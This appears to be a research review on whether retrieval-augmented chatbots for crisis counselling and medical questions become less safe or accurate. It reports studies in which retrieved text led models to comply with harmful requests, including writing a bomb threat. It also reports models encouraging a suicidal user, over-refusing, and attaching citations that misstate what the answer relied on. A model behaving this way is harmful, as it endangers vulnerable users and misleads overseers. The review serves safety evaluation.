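One test used an embedding-based search, as most transcript stores would. Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, refused 97% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval and 68% with it. On a second set, made up of harmful tasks for web agents, refusals fell from 82% to 36%.

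An answer given in place of a refusal isn't always harmful, though. On the first set, Llama's average safety score fell only from 4.83 to 4.59 out of 5, so many of the extra answers were apparently harmless. On the second set, it fell from 4.65 to 3.54, a serious decline. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 harmless prompts, web search made no significant difference to the safety of its replies.

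The paper's claim that the decline in safety doesn't depend on the amount or quality of retrieval rests on two comparisons. Retrieving a single document caused most of the decline, and running four rounds of search with ten documents each increased it only slightly. Using a better search method, which found 50% of the relevant documents on a separate fact-checking task instead of 17%, didn't increase the decline.

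In these comparisons, the amount of text and the quality of the search mattered little. Yu and colleagues never compared on-topic documents with random ones, or harmful documents with safe ones, so we can't tell from their results whether the content mattered. The four conditions in RAG-Safety-Bench allow both comparisons, and the content made a large difference there.

The agents' prompts also included tools and instructions for using them, which the plain models' prompts did not. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that such additions alone can greatly reduce refusals of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of these requests as an ordinary chatbot, but 3% when its prompt also gave it an agent's role, instructions for using tools and descriptions of the tools. Part of the decline that Yu and colleagues measured may therefore come from the agents'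 prompts rather than from retrieval. A simple counselling chatbot would avoid this part, because a separate program runs the search and the model's prompt includes no tools.

### Content, topic, length and instructions

Harmful content in the retrieved text is the best-supported explanation for the unsafe answers. Every model that An and colleagues tested gave more unsafe answers with unsafe paragraphs than with safe ones, and every model in RAG-Safety-Bench did worst when given an article that contained the answer to the harmful question. But harmful content can't explain why unsafe answers also rose after safe paragraphs.

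The topic seems to explain some of that rise. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, together with real web pages. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page, fetched with a tool | 1.72 |
| On-topic page opposing the harmful act, fetched with a tool | 2.25 |
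| On-topic pages of all kinds, placed in the prompt | 2.47 |
| On-topic pages of all kinds, fetched with a tool | 2.66 |

Even pages that warned against the act made the models more compliant. Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after reading a page on how fire wardens should respond to such threats. The page contained only evacuation and reporting procedures, so the model must have supplied the threat's other details. When Nawal and colleagues masked the topic-specific words but kept the page's opposition to the act, refusals returned. Replacing the pages with summaries lowered the harm score, but it was still 0.58 points higher than with no page. Giving the models only the best-matching excerpts raised it by 0.88 points, about as much as full pages did.

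Nawal and colleagues' study and RAG-Safety-Bench largely agree on the three models they share, even though on-topic articles had only a small effect in RAG-Safety-Bench. With an opposing page, the harm score rose by 0.93 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it fell by 0.05 for Gemma-3-12B. Scores rose by an average of 0.70 for the four Qwen models in Nawal and colleagues' study and by 0.20 for the other four models. So the topic can matter a great deal, but mainly in some model families.

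Prompt length is a weaker explanation. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue against it because random articles made the models safer, but their random articles could be much shorter than the on-topic ones. In the example they print, the random articles total about 8,300 characters and the on-topic ones about 33,900. Pan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by padding an ordinary chatbot prompt with harmless descriptions until it was about as long as an agent's prompt.

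They then measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The padding lowered Llama's score only from 0.927 to 0.916, whereas the full agent prompt lowered it to 0.740. The padding lowered Qwen3-8B's score somewhat more, from 0.901 to 0.867. A few short excerpts are therefore unlikely to do much harm through length alone, though a client's whole history might.

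The instruction to answer from sources is harder to rule out as a cause. Yu and colleagues suggest that it makes the model concentrate on gathering information instead of judging the request. The instruction isn't enough by itself, since harm didn't rise when Nawal and colleagues used the same wording with off-topic pages. Its exact wording may not matter much. An and colleagues got nearly the same results when they told models to use their own knowledge as well as the paragraphs.

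But in these experiments, every model given on-topic text was also asked to answer from it, so the topic may do harm only in combination with that instruction. Timing also has some effect, as the average harm score was 2.44 instead of 2.66 when models fetched the page for a harmless request and received the harmful request afterwards.

This matters for counselling because Al Kafi and colleagues' prompt included an instruction of this kind. A developer could instead describe the transcripts as examples of how counsellors reply, and tell the model to deal with any danger first. That might help, but Yu and colleagues' results with safety reminders suggest it wouldn't be enough. Llama 3.2 refused 82% of the harmful web tasks without search and 65% when it could search Wikipedia. Reminders to consider safety before searching and before answering raised the second figure only to 75%.

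### Newer and larger models

Retrieval reduces refusals less in larger models. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 in four sizes. On the harmful web tasks, the smallest version's refusal rate fell from 82% to 24% when it could search Wikipedia, while the rate for the largest, with 27 billion weights, fell from 91% to 70%.

Nawal and colleagues also tried opposing pages on six commercial or larger models. The harm score rose by 0.07 for Claude Sonnet and o4-mini and by 0.09 for GPT-4, increases too small to worry about much in practice. It rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Better safety training can evidently make a model resistant, but a model from a well-known developer may still be vulnerable.

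None of these models is among today's leading ones, which no published study appears to have tested on harmful requests with and without retrieved documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They invite researchers with internal access to those models to run the test.

The closest recent work, *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), tested three leading models with and without web search on questions people had really asked chatbots. Search didn't consistently make the answers safer, fairer or more reliable. Poor handling of vulnerable people was among the four most common failures. But few of the questions called for a refusal, so the study provides little evidence on whether retrieval weakens refusals.

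Newer models aren't necessarily safe on suicide even before retrieval is added. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports tests without retrieval in which GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 12% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, gave harmful responses to 0.4%. Because the rate varies so much between versions of one company's model, a helpline would have to repeat any test of retrieval whenever it changed models.

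### Conversations about distress

Emotional conversations can change a model's behaviour without any retrieval. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activations of three open models while the models answered questions normally and while they played hundreds of other characters, such as a ghost or a bard. The average difference between the two sets of activations provided a scale for how far a model has moved from its default manner as a helpful assistant.

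They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their default manner when helping with programming or writing, and moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

In one of these conversations, Qwen told an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever", and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues replayed both conversations while limiting how far the activations could move from the default, and the models then encouraged contact with other people. This suggests the drift contributed to the bad replies, though the researchers chose these conversations as illustrations.

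In a separate test, models that had moved further from their default manner while playing a character were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next turn (the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52). But playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, even though the two characters were about equally far from the default assistant.

Lu and colleagues didn't test retrieval, which could plausibly move a model away from its default or keep it closer. A retrieved transcript adds a stranger's distress to the client's own, which might draw the model further away. But a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which retrieval doesn't change. When the researchers pushed models that had not yet had assistant training towards the assistant end of the scale, those models more often described themselves in supportive roles such as therapist. The calm replies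 of a good counsellor in a transcript might therefore keep a model closer to its default. Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment that measures the model's position with and without transcripts in the prompt.

### What crisis transcripts add to the prompt

When a helpline's system searches for past chats that resemble a suicidal message, it should normally retrieve chats about suicide. Random text would mean that the search had failed.

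Some crisis transcripts will also contain harmful answers, because clients describe what they have considered or tried. Suppose a client listed her medicines and explained which one she thought would kill her, and the counsellor persuaded her to hand them to a neighbour. The transcript is an excellent example of crisis counselling, but if the next client asks which medicines are dangerous, it contains an answer. Masking names and places would leave that answer in the store. A helpline should therefore remove details of methods too, which would address the cause of harm with the best evidence and take very little away from the counselling examples.

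Transcripts, unlike encyclopaedia articles, show somebody acting, which may be a safety concern. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents that had responded safely sometimes responded unsafely after retrieving records of harmless past tasks. The records emphasised carrying out actions, such as lighting something in a household, that could be dangerous in a different situation.

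In a crisis transcript, however, the counsellor may decline to discuss methods and ask whether the client is alone, which is what a chatbot should copy. We can't tell from the web pages that opposed harmful acts whether this would work, because they contained arguments against the act but no examples of how to answer someone who asks about it.

Crisis transcripts could also cause the opposite error. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how harmful text among the retrieved passages can make a model refuse a harmless question. For example, a man may want only to talk about his guilt over his brother's suicide. If the search fills the prompt with other clients' suicide plans, the model might refuse to discuss the subject with him.

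Refusing harmful requests is only part of safe counselling. Oh and colleagues found extra failures when their chatbot always retrieved guidance, and none of these involved a request it should have refused. A useful test for a helpline would ask a model questions about suicide with no transcripts, with transcripts that include details of methods, and with the same transcripts with those details removed. Counsellors would check whether each reply gave away dangerous information, and whether it asked about immediate danger and offered a way to get help.

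## Medical answers checked by experts with and without retrieval

Medicine has much better evidence than counselling on whether retrieval makes ordinary answers more accurate and complete. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had eighteen people with medical training check what a system retrieved, what it cited and what it answered. Most studies score only the final answer, which makes it hard to tell whether the search failed or the model didn't use good results.

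### What an answer must contain

Kim and colleagues used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 from practice material for the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. With retrieval, the prompt included the 16 passages that an embedding-based search ranked highest in a collection of research articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia.

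The researchers judged passages and answers against the same must-have statements, each a single fact that an adequate answer has to include. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, one might be that the rash doesn't spread from person to person. The 200 questions had 1,924 of these statements, or nearly ten each. Clinicians had already marked them for the patients' questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o picked them out of experts' explanations, and a medical student who labelled a sample agreed with it 81% of the time.

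| Stage | What the annotators judged | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | Whether each passage supported each must-have statement | 30,784 |
| Selecting | Which retrieved passages each citation came from | 26,032 |
| Answering | Whether each statement in the answer was factual | 15,970 |
| Answering | Whether the answer contained each must-have statement | 7,696 |

The raters made 80,482 judgements in total. Nine medical students judged the passages and citations, and nine residents or clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. The raters agreed well except on whether a statement was factual, where agreement corrected for chance was only 0.51.

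### Questions with no relevant passage

A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one must-have statement. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages did, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage at all. If every passage had the same independent chance of being relevant, far fewer questions would have had none:

$$(1-0.218)^{16}=0.782^{16}\approx 0.02$$

That is 2%, or four of the 200 questions, but the actual number was 62. Mixing easier and harder questions explains only a little of the difference, because the gap also appears within each set.

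| Questions | Relevant passages | Expected to have none | Actually had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| From patients | 28.1% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Exam-style | 15.5% | 6.8% | 37% |

So some questions had no relevant passages among the first 16, while the rest had about five each. A larger k may not help the questions with none, because if the first 16 passages are all irrelevant, the next 16 may well be too. Kim and colleagues found that retrieving more passages added needed facts only gradually and lowered the share that were relevant.

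Even with 16 passages, the search found support for only 40.7% of the must-have statements. Embedding search favours text that resembles the question, but the fact needed to answer it may not, for example when the answer depends on a sign that separates two similar diseases. Text can also resemble the question and be irrelevant. For the question about poison ivy, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

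Clustering would also make the outlook for the Dutch helpline worse than the calculation implied, because the calculation assumed that suggestions were independent. If the failures are mostly on long, personal messages with no close equivalent in the store, the sixth to tenth suggestions will add much less.

### Relevant passages ignored and irrelevant ones cited

Both models were poor at selecting relevant passages from those retrieved. Only 41.3% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and only 43.0% of those Llama cited. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages retrieved, and Llama cited about a quarter. The passages GPT-4o cited supported 30.6% of the must-have statements, and those Llama cited supported 22.1%.

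Even with real sources in the prompt, the models cited others. About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage. The researchers checked whether a sample of these existed and couldn't verify 77% of them. For GPT-4o, 11% of references came from outside the retrieved passages, and the researchers couldn't verify 13% of the ones they sampled.

Some of the "irrelevant" citations may have been reasonable, because a passage can support a useful remark without containing a must-have fact. But others were clearly bad. GPT-4o told one person that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose to examine how the body handles the drug but didn't address which dose was safe. A model using transcripts can make the same mistake by assuming that something is safe to suggest because a counsellor once suggested it.

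### Facts that disappeared from the answers

With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of answers that included every must-have statement also fell slightly for both models.

GPT-4o's fall is 12 answers out of 200. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points lower to 3 points higher. The true interval may be narrower because both sets are answers to the same questions. But the annotators agreed only moderately on what was factual, so I take this as good evidence that ordinary retrieval brought no large improvement and weaker evidence that it did harm.

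The omissions are more informative. Kim and colleagues grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to the passage supporting each one, then compared how fully each model's answers covered them with and without retrieval, counting a partly covered statement as half.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, without and with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7%, 66.8% | 51.9%, 57.1% |
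| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2%, 58.8% | 52.0%, 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1%, 56.4% | 46.7%, 39.4% |

The rows for retrieved passages are hard to interpret because a model tends to cite a passage when it uses a fact from it, so sorting by citation partly sorts by whether the fact reached the answer. The last row doesn't have this problem, because the search happened before the model wrote anything. Llama could supply 46.7% of those facts by itself, but only 39.4% when it had 16 passages that didn't contain them. It seems to have left out facts it knew because the passages were about something else.

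In counselling, retrieval might lead a model to leave out a question rather than a fact. Suppose that without transcripts it would ask a newly bereaved man whether he has thought about ending his life. If it receives five excerpts in which the counsellor offers comfort without asking, perhaps because the question came earlier in each chat, it may do the same. Nobody has tested this, but comparing the same model's replies with and without transcripts would show whether it happens.

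### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weaknesses. To improve the search, they had the model answer the question without retrieval and used that answer as the query. An answer that names possible diagnoses can find passages that a search using the patient's own description would miss.

They also added a filter, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the annotators' judgements of 3,200 passages. It removed any of the top 256 results that didn't seem to contain needed evidence. If it removed all of them, the model answered without any passages.

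They tested the repaired system on 2,374 new exam questions with nine models, including several newer than GPT-4o.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
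| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The repair beat ordinary retrieval with every model, but the two strongest models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, did best with no retrieval. On 1,278 published clinical cases, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the repair recovered most of that loss.

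Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know much of what the store contains. Today's leading models are stronger than GPT-5.4, and I expect them to gain even less from textbooks. Retrieval can still supply what no model could have learned in training, such as a guideline issued last month or a patient's own notes. For a helpline, this would be its referral rules, the opening hours of local services and the client's earlier sessions.

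When a model searches with its own answer, a wrong first guess can misdirect the search. In one case, the model's first answer suggested that a child had a parvovirus infection, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne disease the child had. A counselling system that searched this way could make the same error with Maria. If its first draft treated her fights with her partner as ordinary quarrels, it would search for chats about ordinary quarrels.

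The repair may also have done little for questions where the original search found no relevant passages. Annotators examined the top eight passages for 27 of the clinical cases. The share of relevant passages rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage went from five to six. This is consistent with some questions being hard to search for by any method, but 27 cases are too few to confirm it.

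Better average quality also did not mean fewer dangerous omissions. Dermatologists reviewed lists of possible diagnoses that Llama-3.1-8B had produced for 40 hospital patients. They considered 36.7% of its top three diagnoses appropriate without retrieval and 46.7% with the repaired system. But with every method, the lists missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 cases.

### Studies in which retrieval helped

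Other medical studies are more favourable. Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) pooled comparisons of RAG systems with baseline models on clinical tasks in *Improving Large Language Model Applications in Biomedicine with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They found an odds ratio of 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for a model that succeeds 70% of the time without retrieval,

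$$\frac{0.70}{0.30}\times 1.35\approx 3.15\qquad \frac{3.15}{1+3.15}\approx 76\%$$

The interval corresponds to about 74% to 78%. That is a useful gain, and Kim and colleagues' results for a weak model are compatible with it. Their repaired system raised Llama-3.1-8B's exam accuracy, with an odds ratio of about 1.31. For GPT-5.4 with ordinary retrieval, the odds ratio was 0.84.

A pooled figure like this reflects the typical test in the literature, which often gives a model a small store built for one specialty and asks questions whose answers should be in the store. For example, *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* tested a small Llama model on 100 invented consultations about the dyes used in medical scans. The model hallucinated in 8% of its replies without retrieval and in none with it, a difference unlikely to be due to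 chance (p = 0.012).

The same study gives reason for caution about LLM judges. They preferred the small model with retrieval to GPT-4o mini, but the radiologist, who didn't know which system had written each reply, ranked GPT-4o mini higher.

In *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input*, retrieving from textbooks and guidelines raised GPT-4o's accuracy on three Japanese radiotherapy exams by up to 16.1%.

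Retrieval should help most when the questions are about one guideline, because the answer is bound to be in the store, but even then it doesn't guarantee a gain. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* tested ten models on a guideline for preventing heart infections with antibiotics and found no statistically significant improvement with retrieval. In a letter about that study, *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) point out that retrieval lowered accuracy in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

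The favourable results are therefore real, and a counselling service could reasonably hope for something similar when a client asks which number to call or whether two medicines are safe together. They are much weaker evidence that retrieving past transcripts would help, because a developer can make sure that a set of guidelines answers questions about those guidelines, but can't make sure that a set of past chats contains the right reply to the next client's message.

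### Citations that the model attached afterwards

A cited passage can support an answer without having helped produce it. Citations, which developers often present as a safeguard because readers can check them, can therefore mislead readers about where an answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and influenced the model to make it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then look for a passage that supports this. The citation is correct but not faithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

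Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether copying a few words into a passage would change which passage a model cited. Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words from a sentence into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again. The passage that supported the sentence stayed in the prompt, so a model that cited by meaning had no good reason to change its citation.

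In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary.

On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 145 of 1,123 cases, or 13%. On a set based on web pages, it moved in 3% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often, which suggests that rewarding correct answers doesn't make a model's citations more faithful.

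Wallat and colleagues had reported a much higher rate, 57%, in a similar test of Command R+, a larger model designed for RAG. They counted only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. The rate would still be at least 36% if every case were counted, so it must also depend on the model or on other details of the test.

Neither figure measures the share of all citations that are unfaithful. If a citation stays in place, the model may still have added it afterwards. A model might also have learned the answer from the Ledger article but cited a different passage. The experiments show that a citation can follow surface wording, which makes it poor evidence of what the model relied on.

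When a supervisor investigates a bad counselling reply, the past conversation the chatbot cites may not be the one that led to the advice. If the chatbot told Maria to confront her partner, for example, it might cite a chat that shares a phrase with the reply, even though the advice came from Anna's chat. The supervisor would then correct or delete the wrong transcript. A better check is to remove each retrieved transcript in turn, generate the reply again several times and see when the advice disappears.

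### How well models keep to a document

A grounding benchmark tests whether an answer stays within a document given to the model. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report results for one such benchmark, FACTS Grounding, and for a closed-book test of factual questions. Google built both tests, and automated judges scored the answers.

| Model | Keeping to the document | Closed-book facts |
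|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Even the best model failed about a quarter of the time with the document in its prompt. More knowledge didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Pro had far more knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept to the document less closely, and GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5. Upgrading to a newer model therefore won't necessarily make answers follow the retrieved text more closely.

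All of these models now have successors. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader by March 2026 on both the closed-book test (78.9%) and a related test of answering with web search (85.6%). Neither score measures how well the model keeps to a supplied document.

A higher grounding score would be useful in a chatbot that explains a leaflet about antidepressants, but it could be a disadvantage in one that retrieves other people's conversations. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that require expert knowledge or analysis of tone, and a counsellor needs both in almost every message.

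### Which parts of a counselling reply a passage can confirm

Medical questions suit this kind of testing because experts can list the facts an answer needs. Counselling replies contain some such facts, but they often aren't the most important part. For example, a man might tell a chatbot late at night that he stopped taking his antidepressant a week ago, feels dizzy, and thinks his wife would be better off without him. A good reply might include the following sentences.

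| Sentence in the reply | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| "Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can make you dizzy." | A current guideline or the medicine's leaflet |
| "The out-of-hours doctor is available until eight." | The service's own listing |
| "It sounds as if you've been dealing with this alone." | Only the man himself |
| "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" | Nothing, because it's a question |

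Kim and colleagues' method would score only the facts about the medicine and the doctor. Before the annotators checked an answer for factual errors, GPT-4o removed statements with nothing to verify, including general comments and rephrasings of the question. That is sensible for a medical answer, but in this reply it would remove the sentence about being alone and the question about suicide. The reply would get the same factuality score if the chatbot had never asked about suicide.

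The must-have list could also include things a reply has to do. For this man, counsellors might write "asks directly about suicide" and "offers a way to reach someone tonight". They could then follow each item through the same three stages. For the first item, they would check whether any retrieved excerpt showed a counsellor asking about suicide, if so whether the model took up the question or only the tone, and whether the reply asked about suicide. A second list could name what the reply must not do, such as mention another client's wife or suggest restarting the tablets at the old dose without medical advice.

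Such lists would be harder to agree on than medical ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not capture every acceptable answer, and two good counsellors could open this conversation quite differently. Short lists limited to matters of danger would reduce the problem, but warmth, timing and tact would have to be judged some other way.

Facts in transcripts go out of date, so they should be handled separately. A counsellor may have given the correct number for a local crisis team in 2023, and a chatbot that copies it today could send someone to a disconnected line. A helpline could strip phone numbers, opening hours and drug doses from its stored chats and keep them in a directory that staff update. A program could then check every number in a reply against the directory before the client sees it.
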